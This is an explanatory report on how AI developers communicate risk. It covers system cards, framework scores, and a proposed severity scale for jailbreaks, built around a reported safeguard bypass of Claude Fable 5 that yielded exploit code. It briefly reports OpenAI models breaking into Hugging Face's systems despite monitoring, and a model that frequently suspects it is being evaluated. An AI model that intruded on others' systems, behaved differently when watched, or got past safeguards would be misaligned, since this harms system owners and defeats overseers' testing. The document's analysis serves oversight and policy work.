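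The trial also cannot show what later models do, because the newest model it tested is now more than a year old. The participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the danger from a skilled team or to a novice's chances of completing a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Showing whether GPT-6 Astra gives novices meaningful help would require a new trial.

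### "Low risk" and safeguards that outsiders cannot test

Accusations that a developer has understated a danger are harder to test because they usually concern residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Outsiders can sometimes repeat a capability test, but a "low risk" rating often depends on monitoring, internal security and staff procedures that only the company can see.

A small correction by Anthropic illustrates the problem. On the day it launched Mythos Preview, the company published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risk that the model would act against its developer's intentions. Three days later, Anthropic clarified in the report's changelog that red-teamers, who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested only one key component of the company's monitoring system.

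This is a modest case of deflation. A reader of the original text could have believed that the whole system had survived an attack, when testers had attacked only part of it. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the text publicly, but an outsider could hardly have found the error, since only the company knew what the testers had attacked.

OpenAI's monitoring had a more serious failure in 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, the company strengthened its security, but the new defences soon failed too. Its monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't stop the model, and staff ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. This account comes from 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese financial news article that summarises an essay by former OpenAI employee David Robinson. A reader told only that OpenAI "monitors" its models would probably expect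 a faster response.

#### Models that suspect a test

A developer can also underestimate risk if its model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security reported that the model voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In December, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of the model had considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

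Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the developer will measure a rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real cases, the rate in real use will be 8.2%, about six times as high.

The 1% and 10% are invented, and suspicion does not necessarily improve behaviour. A model might take more risks if it concluded that a scenario was fictional and nobody could get hurt, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. But suspicion clearly weakens the evidence for a confident "low". A developer could deal with this by separately reporting the rate for cases where the model showed no suspicion, though a model may not express its suspicions.

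#### Missing and late system cards

A developer can make a danger sound smaller by publishing nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. xAI published the card about six weeks later. An earlier draft of xAI's safety framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version in August.

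The xAI case looks more like understating the danger than most cases do, because the model's result was above a draft threshold and readers could not learn this from the final document. xAI may have had good reasons for dropping the thresholds, since companies often change drafts. Even so, customers used the model for weeks without the information they needed to judge it.

Google was also late with the system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available in March 2025, about three weeks before the first card. A delay matters most when a model is new, because that is when journalists write about it and customers decide whether to use it. Without a card, readers can easily mistake the absence of a warning for a finding that the model is safe, although a missing card does not show that the model is dangerous either.

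### Criticism from former staff

Robinson is an unusually well-placed critic of OpenAI's safety language because he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

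His main complaint was about OpenAI's culture. He wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and that its failures were growing along with its models. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

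OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests, which is some evidence that those tests can stop a product.

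Robinson's criticism bears more on phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" than on the results in OpenAI's system cards, which it does not show were misreported. Such phrases are accurate only if people run the safeguards well. If staff are rushing from one launch to the next, as he says, a system card can describe the design of the safeguards accurately and still make readers too confident. OpenAI's reply lists improvements but gives no figure, such as how quickly it now responds to an alarm, that would let an outsider decide who is right.

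Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying teams had increasing influence over what it considered appropriate to publish about AI's risks. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. If he was right, people whose job was to protect the company's image reviewed some of its published language, but he did not supply before-and-after text showing how much the wording changed.

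Departing staff are also not a representative sample, because people who think the safeguards are adequate have little reason to resign or write an essay about it. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, and noted that their reasons varied. A resignation is a good reason to look for evidence, especially when the person has seen the confidential record, but the number of resignations doesn't measure how accurately a company describes the danger.

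### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much developers' promises commit them to. In a study first published in December 2025 and later revised, they graded twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. One researcher usually made the first assessment in each area, and two others reviewed all the scores.

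| Developer | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
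| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point. It would score three times the median, so developers could improve a lot by copying each other.

Stelling and colleagues wanted each framework to state the maximum risk the developer would accept, with both a probability and a severity. All twelve developers scored below 25% on this, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a number of deaths but no probability.

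Many frameworks also use discretionary phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises only to consider pausing can continue development without breaking its promise. Such wording makes it impossible to test whether the language overstates or understates the danger, because no later event would contradict it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to guiding a company's own staff than to holding the company to account.

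The scores rate written commitments, so a company with excellent unwritten practices would score badly, and one that ignored its own promises could score well. The authors acknowledge that other graders might disagree. A rival assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it looked at more than the frameworks. The authors also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

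A low score means that outsiders have less to hold the developer to. It doesn't show that the developer's models are dangerous, or even that the developer understates their danger.

### Why motive does not settle the matter

Most of the motives usually attributed to companies can lead them to either overstate or understate a danger. Critics often treat motive as proof of exaggeration, arguing, for example, that a company that sells security tools must be exaggerating its warnings because it gains from making hackers sound frightening.

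| Influence | Reason to make danger sound greater | Reason to make danger sound smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A model too dangerous to release sounds impressive | Customers may avoid a product they think unsafe |
| Investors | Dangerous ability suggests a technical lead | Danger suggests delays, lawsuits and lost sales |
| Regulation | Strict rules may burden smaller rivals more | An alarming finding may bring stricter rules |
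| Liability | A clear warning may help the company after a disaster | A specific admission or promise may become evidence against it |
| Rivals | The company can appear to be ahead | A severe rating may trigger safeguards that slow it down |

California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less or to use vaguer language. Stelling and colleagues see the opposite danger in public rankings like their own, which may encourage companies to make impressive commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

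Even a clear motive to exaggerate or downplay a danger would not show that a claim about it was false. If a company would announce that it had a dangerous model whether or not it did, the announcement would carry no information, and a reader who had thought there was a 30% chance of such a model should still think 30%. The motive is a reason to ignore the announcement and look for other evidence.

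A company's warning is more credible when acting on it means losing revenue. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, at least temporarily, and OpenAI delayed Astra. A company with nothing to worry about would usually prefer the revenue. This evidence is also imperfect, because exclusivity can be good marketing, as Trent suggested of Mythos, and outsiders do not know how much either company lost. Independent tests were more useful in both cases. Critics have motives too, since writers can gain readers by calling something hype or by predicting catastrophe.

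### Overstating the ability and understating the risk

The same document can both overstate and understate the danger. A developer may exaggerate how powerful its model is and also how well it has the model under control. Both errors flatter the company by making it look brilliant and responsible.

A system card can overstate a model's risk without safeguards and also understate its risk with them. Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, estimates that the chance of an attack causing $1 billion in damage is one in twenty each year without safeguards and one in ten thousand with them. This assumes the safeguards stop all but 1 in 500 attacks. If the true chance without safeguards is one in fifty, and the safeguards miss 1 attack in 20, the chance with safeguards is one in a thousand. The system card has then overstated the risk without safeguards by a factor of 2.5 and understated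 the risk with them by a factor of ten.

The Mythos Preview launch was a mild example of this. In the system card, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in test scores, and the company's count of severe flaws later fell by more than a third when checked. Its risk report, published the same day, needed the correction about how much of the monitoring system testers had attacked. Two corrections don't establish a pattern, particularly since the leap itself was real, but they show why calling a whole launch "hype" or "whitewash" can miss half of the problem.

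Developers sometimes overstate a model's ability deliberately and with good reason, as OpenAI did when it counted Astra's refusals as correct answers in a biology test. Applying the same caution to safeguards would mean reporting the worst plausible failure rate. If developers report an upper limit for ability but a best estimate for safeguards, they are being cautious only about ability, and readers may not notice the switch.

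### What polls can say about the effect of wording

Opinion polls are poor evidence that developers' wording has made people worried about AI. The Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in August 2023. This rise came before either Anthropic or OpenAI had formal severity labels. Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

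The timing does not rule out an effect from alarming language in general. In the spring of 2023, prominent researchers and company leaders signed public letters about the risks of AI, including extinction, that were widely covered. People were also using chatbots for the first time and reading about jobs and cheating in schools. The polls cannot separate these influences. By 2025 Pew's figure was 50%, so two years of system cards had not visibly changed it.

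Polls from autumn 2026 have the same limitation. In September, a Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. OpenAI rated Astra Critical that month, but there was also a much-publicised resignation from Anthropic. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Someone could give that answer because they were worried about electricity bills, even if they had never heard of a system card.

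The wording of the questions also affects the answers. "Somewhat or very concerned" combines mild unease and real fear in one figure. Neither poll asked how dangerous people thought a particular model was, so a figure of 73% can't be compared with the evidence to show whether the public overestimates or underestimates the danger.

A survey experiment could isolate the effect of a label. Researchers would randomly give some people a news item saying that a model had "reached Critical", and others the same item with a plain description of what the model did in tests instead. Both groups would estimate the chance that the model would cause serious harm within a year. With 1,000 people in each group, the researchers could expect to detect a difference of about six percentage points in the share who thought serious harm likely. A third group could read the label with its definition, which would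 show whether the definition changes what people believe.

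## How would the proposed severity scale for jailbreaks work?

In June 2026, a disagreement about one jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic and the US government had no common way to describe how serious the jailbreak was, so the company began drafting one with several partners. The draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, uses the same five words as CVSS, from None to Critical, to grade jailbreaks that get past a model's safeguards against being used for hacking.

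### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

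According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, which alarmed the administration about national security. The administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, so the claim probably added to an existing worry.

Anthropic, by contrast, says that researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, not Mythos 5, and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At the time, Anthropic called this a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, whereas a universal one unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

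Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic shared a copy of the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. She read it and said that Anthropic was not paying her. She described the prompts as defensive requests (quoted in Willison, 2026) and argued that a model unable to answer them would be worse at fixing bugs.

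The two sides may have been grading different things. The official was concerned that someone had bypassed the protections on a model that Anthropic itself says can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic graded the answers the model gave once the protections failed. Its comparison is good evidence that those answers gave attackers little they did not already have, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have unblocked on harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it did not publish the tests behind that claim.

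Anthropic's own categories also complicate its case. In July it listed exploit development among the high-risk activities it wanted Fable 5 to block, although security professionals do this work every day. Under that list, the safeguards should have stopped the exploit demonstration, even though it added almost nothing to existing tools.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary coding work more often. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Another part of the department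 had restricted the model because the old safeguards failed.

Both sides could expect more disputes like this one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued on 26 June that the government needed a standing process for collecting jailbreak reports in one place, assessing their severity and responding accordingly.

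### Four scores and five levels

Anthropic published its draft scale in early July. Its partners in the work include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers wrote the original report. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

| Axis | What the rater decides | Lowest score | Highest score |
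|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that existing tools do not already provide | Expert-level output, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | A great deal of skilled prompting and many retries | Works on a single prompt, or within a try or two |
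| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or as good as public |

The rating then takes four steps:

1. The rater scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the rating stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, which Anthropic also calls None or Informational.
2. Otherwise, the rater scores the other three axes.
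3. The rater adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). CJS-0 is also possible.
4. The rater may raise the level if it seems to underestimate the real danger, but may not lower it.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity level. The jailbreak might have produced one very dangerous result, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The model's developer might have no way to block it soon. Or it might combine with other known jailbreaks to create a much larger risk.

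Capability gain depends on skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on skill in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore give excellent help to expert hackers but be so awkward to use that few of them could get it to work. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if an expert has to pick the few useful answers out of many wrong ones.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless example of SQL injection, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

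Unlike a CVSS base score, a CJS level depends partly on how hard the technique is to find, so it is closer to a measure of risk than of severity in the strict sense. A technique that only its discoverer knows scores 0 for discoverability, and the score rises if someone posts it online. The post doesn't change how much damage each use could do, but it lets more people use the technique. Readers therefore need to know when the rater assigned the level.

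### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, software that many Java programs use to record what they do. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds this flaw.

Anthropic assumes that no other model or tool could have found Log4Shell in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of servers, one that nobody else knew about, so its capability gain would have been high. Today every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. An attacker who jailbroke a model to find it would gain nothing, so capability gain is 0, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating changes because other tools can now find the flaw, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

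Log4Shell's CVSS base score has stayed at 10.0, which is reasonable because a server that still runs the vulnerable software is in as much danger as ever. It is also reasonable for the jailbreak scale to give a lower score, because a jailbroken model adds nothing to that danger.

A moving baseline also helps a developer decide what to fix first. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help defenders find flaws that other widely available models can find, and to block help only with flaws that those models cannot find. If the baseline were fixed at 2021, almost any help with finding flaws would count as a large gain, and Anthropic could not use the scale to identify the jailbreaks that need urgent attention.

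However, levels assigned at different times are not comparable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. If a company reported ten CJS-3 jailbreaks in 2026 and two in 2027, its safeguards might have improved, or public tools might have caught up with its model.

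### Does it make sense to add the scores?

The scores are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. A capability gain of 4 is more than a gain of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Anthropic nevertheless wants each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding scores can produce levels that are each several times as serious as the last if every point multiplies the danger by the same amount. Suppose each point on any axis doubles the danger. A jailbreak with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 2 would total 8 and be 2³ × 2² × 2¹ × 2² = 2⁸ = 256 times as dangerous as one at the bottom of the scale. If each level covered four points, it would be 2⁴ = 16 times as serious as the one below it. Earthquake magnitudes work similarly.

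The zero rule fits this reading well. If the danger is a product and a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing, the product should be zero no matter how public or easy the technique is, whereas a plain sum could still be high. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* has no such rule. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and scores each one from 0 to 10 as a weighted average: 25% for the number of vendors affected, 15% for the number of models affected, 30% for the technique's flexibility across subjects, and 30% for the danger of the resulting output. A technique with zero for danger and full marks on everything else would get 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.3) = 7 from 0DIN, but CJS-0 on the CJS scale.

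One point is much less likely to mean the same thing on every CJS axis. Suppose a point of discoverability multiplies the danger by ten, because far more people can then obtain the technique, while a point of breadth only doubles it. Two more points of discoverability would make a jailbreak 100 times as dangerous, and two more points of breadth only 4 times as dangerous, but either change would raise the total by two. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit", and claiming much more than that would require data on real attacks.

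Very different jailbreaks can also have the same total. One might give experts a powerful new attack (4) but work on a single flaw, take great skill to use and be known only to a trusted reporter (0 for each). Another might give slight help (1), work on a few tasks (1), take some effort (1) and be fairly hard to find (1). Both total 4. A developer would want to fix the first before others learned of it, but might leave the second until the next routine update. The rater could raise the first one's level, but would be relying on judgement rather than the sum. Publishing the four scores beside the level, as CVSS users publish the vector, would at least show readers which kind of jailbreak it was.

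### Would two raters agree?

Anthropic's draft does not report a trial of the scale with independent raters, so the best guide to how consistently people would apply it is experience with CVSS. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, CVSS users often contradicted their own earlier ratings. There is little reason to expect more consistent ratings from a new scale with terms such as "severe consequences".

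Some of the axes should be easier to score than others. A tester can measure breadth by trying the technique on a fixed list of tasks, and ease of weaponization by counting the attempts needed. Discoverability is easy to score at the extremes, though it is hard to know whether a criminal group has quietly found the same technique. Capability gain is the hardest to score, because the rater needs to know what skilled attackers can already do.

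A small disagreement between raters can have the largest effect when it is about capability gain. Suppose that all four axes run from 0 to 4, and that someone finds a jailbreak that is public, takes no effort to use and works on everything, so it scores 4 on the other three axes. If one rater gives it a capability gain of 1, the total is 13 out of 16, which would presumably put it near the top of the scale. If another rater gives it 0, it is CJS-0 despite its other scores. The first rating might justify an emergency response, while the second would mean that no response is needed.

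Either rater might be wrong. If the true gain is slight, 13 looks too high, and the second rater cannot correct it because nobody may lower a level. If the gain is real, CJS-0 understates the severity of a jailbreak that anyone can use. The dispute over Fable 5 was close to this point on the scale. By Anthropic's account, there was little or no gain, which would have settled the rating before anyone considered the other axes. A government official who thought the gain was small but real could have reached a much higher level.

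The scale would therefore not have resolved the two sides' disagreement in June, but it would have made the disagreement clearer. They would have argued about whether weaker models could do the same work, which someone outside both organisations could test, instead of about whether a jailbreak was "narrow".

#### Who decides what attackers already have?

The baseline includes scanners, public exploit tools and other AI models widely available at the time of the assessment. In June, Anthropic chose the models for the comparison and ran the tests itself. Choosing the models fairly takes careful thought.

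Suppose two companies sell equally capable models that both refuse to write a certain kind of attack, and someone discovers a jailbreak that works on both. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as a tool that attackers already have, each will find a capability gain of 0 and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even though attackers had neither tool before the discovery. A fair baseline would have to leave out anything that attackers can get only through the jailbreak under review or a similar one.

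The rater must also decide whether a tester who already knew the answer made the test too easy. A weak model may confirm a flaw when a tester points it to the right file, yet never find that flaw in a million lines of code. Giving the weak model this hint would understate the gain from the stronger model. An independent body could avoid both problems by keeping a dated list of tools and models, with rules for testing them. Raters could then state which edition of this baseline they used to assign a CJS level.

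### How OWASP's scale compares

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, began work on its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) before Anthropic's proposal and had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026. The system covers many kinds of weakness, such as tampering with a model's training data, and initially focuses on AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

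AIVSS builds on the CVSS score of a weakness and accounts for what makes an agent riskier than ordinary software. Suppose the same weakness lets an attacker slip instructions to two agents. One can only summarise emails for a person to read, while the other can send payments without approval. The weakness should score higher in the second agent because that agent can do more harm before anyone notices.

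CJS has no axis for what the jailbroken model can reach and do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article by a founding member of AIVSS, calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but argues that they need to include this. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is very different from a jailbreak of a model that controls a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical.

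Anthropic could reply that it sells one model to many customers, cannot know how each of them has connected it, and has to decide whether to fix the jailbreak for all of them at once. A developer could publish one CJS level for the technique, and each customer could then use something like AIVSS to work out what it means for its own agents. But Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip the second step, because most of them never adjusted CVSS base scores to their own circumstances.

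AIVSS has also borrowed from SSVC, the decision-tree method that CISA now uses to set patching deadlines. CJS levels have no such deadlines. Anthropic promises to begin deploying a preliminary fix for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It has not published a timetable for less severe levels.

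### Who should keep the scale?

Resilient Cyber's main objection is that AI companies own and maintain the scale used to review their own models. Readers would have the same doubts about software companies that graded flaws in their own products, though the article concedes that some do this. Mozilla, for example, rates the flaws in Firefox.

The floor rule answers only part of this objection. It stops a developer from working out a High level and then lowering it to Medium, but it doesn't limit discretion in scoring the axes, which involves the most important judgement. A developer that wanted a lower level could give lower scores instead of overriding the total, and a capability gain of 0 ends the process.

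Companies do have good reasons to be involved. They receive most reports of jailbreaks, they can test a technique against their own safeguards, and they have to fix the weaknesses it exploits. Sending a working jailbreak to a large committee for scoring could also expose it to people who would misuse it. Resilient Cyber agrees that the leading AI companies are a sensible place to start. Anthropic presents the scale as an early draft and asks for criticism from academia, civil society and government. It has also opened a channel on the bug-reporting site HackerOne where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

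For the long term, the article favours having an outside organisation run the scale and suggests OWASP as the most natural choice. Its author has an obvious interest in that choice and discloses it. The rated companies would still be involved if the scale moved there, since the founding members of AIVSS include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. But they would share control with others, including people from NIST, the National Security Agency and the non-profit research organisation MITRE.

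*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, would instead put the government in charge. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set common hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would check that companies complied. The proposal is modelled on how the United States already handles nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens.

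A government scale would be independent of the companies, but the events of June give reason to doubt that the government would be a neutral judge. It had tried to delay the models' release before it heard about the jailbreak, and then it restricted them. It may also keep its criteria secret, which would leave companies and everyone else unable to dispute its scores. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but was not releasing it publicly.

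A compromise would be to divide the work, as CVSS does. An outside body could maintain the definitions and baseline, the developer could propose a level, and CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute could confidentially check the highest and the most disputed levels.

On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are so close to those in Anthropic's July draft that the proposal probably grew out of it. Anthropic did not name OpenAI among its partners in July, but OpenAI is a founding member of the Forum, so both companies are more likely to adopt a Forum scale. This reduces the risk that each developer will invent its own scale, which Resilient Cyber considered the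 worst outcome. The objection about independence still applies, because the scale would rate the Forum's own members.

### Why a CJS level does not rate the model

The Forum's proposal grades techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The headline on Ferreira's article describes it as a "rating system for new AI models", which a reader could easily take to mean that it grades how dangerous each new model is.

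A model's capability rating can differ widely from the severity ratings of its jailbreaks. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity because of what the model can do, but every known jailbreak of Astra might still be CJS-1 if none of them unblocked much. The scale would not apply if someone stole a model's files and removed its safeguards, because the thief would not need a jailbreak. It also would not apply to a model that its developer releases without safeguards, or to harm that a model does on its own initiative, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

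A jailbreak cannot unblock an ability that the model does not have, so a CJS-4 rating with a high capability gain is evidence of a dangerous model as well as a failed safeguard. A record of low ratings is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the safeguards are strong, the model is weak, rival models can already do the same things, or few people have looked for jailbreaks.

The draft also covers only hacking. A jailbreak that got a model to help with a biological weapon would have no CJS level, although it could do at least as much harm. Anthropic handles reports about such weapons through a closed programme, while its channel for cyber jailbreaks is open but unpaid. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that this difference seems to be due to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. Secrecy is easier to justify in biology,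 where a published technique could do damage that no software update would repair. But a closed programme still needs a common scale, because without one, officials who receive a report about a biological jailbreak would have no shared way to judge its severity, as happened with Fable 5 in June.

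## What shared vocabulary would let readers compare developers?

The largest AI developers test for most of the same dangers and worry about helping roughly the same kinds of people, but they disagree about how much help is enough to matter, what to measure that help against, and how much harm counts as severe. A shared vocabulary would have to settle these differences, or at least make them clear to readers.

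### What developers already have in common

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), each of the Forum's six members at the time had a framework that covered at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against people's intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

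The Forum also names two kinds of threshold that are easy to confuse. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if a developer released the model without extra safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" marks whether the risk with safeguards in place is low enough to train or deploy the model. OpenAI's High is an enabling capability threshold, while the Forum classes Meta's Critical as a deployment threshold. Using these two names in system cards would take developers almost no effort, and readers could then see why good safeguards take a model out of Meta's Critical category but not out of OpenAI's High.

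The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard figure for the size of a severe harm. It gives "tens of billions of dollars" as an indication, whereas OpenAI's framework refers to hundreds of billions.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that all six companies used some version of the same test: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. In cybersecurity, the Forum found two common thresholds, which are whether a model significantly helps unskilled attackers and whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish without a person.

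These shared thresholds specify who gets help and with what, but each company decides how much help counts. The Forum acknowledges that "significant", "meaningful" and "material" require judgement, which makes it harder to compare organisations. It also found little agreement on what counts as state-of-the-art security. OpenAI and Irregular had the same problem with the word "hardened" when they tested GPT-6 Astra.

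METR instead compares twelve safety policies by quoting the companies' own words under nine headings, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Readers can quickly find the matching passages and notice which are missing. For example, only seven of the twelve policies included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Two companies' low scores are not comparable if only one of them tried hard to get a high score. METR leaves the companies' definitions as they are, so its comparison helps readers find each company's terms but doesn't replace them with shared ones.

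### Oxford's proposal for standard risk tiers

The most ambitious of these proposals would grade risk instead of ability. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the results of an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes that developers sort AI systems into standard tiers by expected harm, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", with responses to each tier agreed in advance.

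A tier would depend on both likelihood and severity. In one of the memo's examples, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. If nobody can estimate such numbers usefully, developers would judge a model against agreed scenarios, and if that fails too, they would use capability thresholds. Caputo and colleagues think numerical estimates would work best in cybersecurity. It has a long record of past attacks and existing systems for reporting new ones, and AI will probably cause small cyber harms before large ones.

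The memo also recommends a safety buffer, so that a measurement error doesn't put a dangerous system in a mild tier. If a tier begins at a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack, and the developer's estimates could be too low by a factor of three, the developer would move a system into that tier once its estimate reached about 0.33%. The buffers would be larger in the higher tiers, where mistakes would do more harm.

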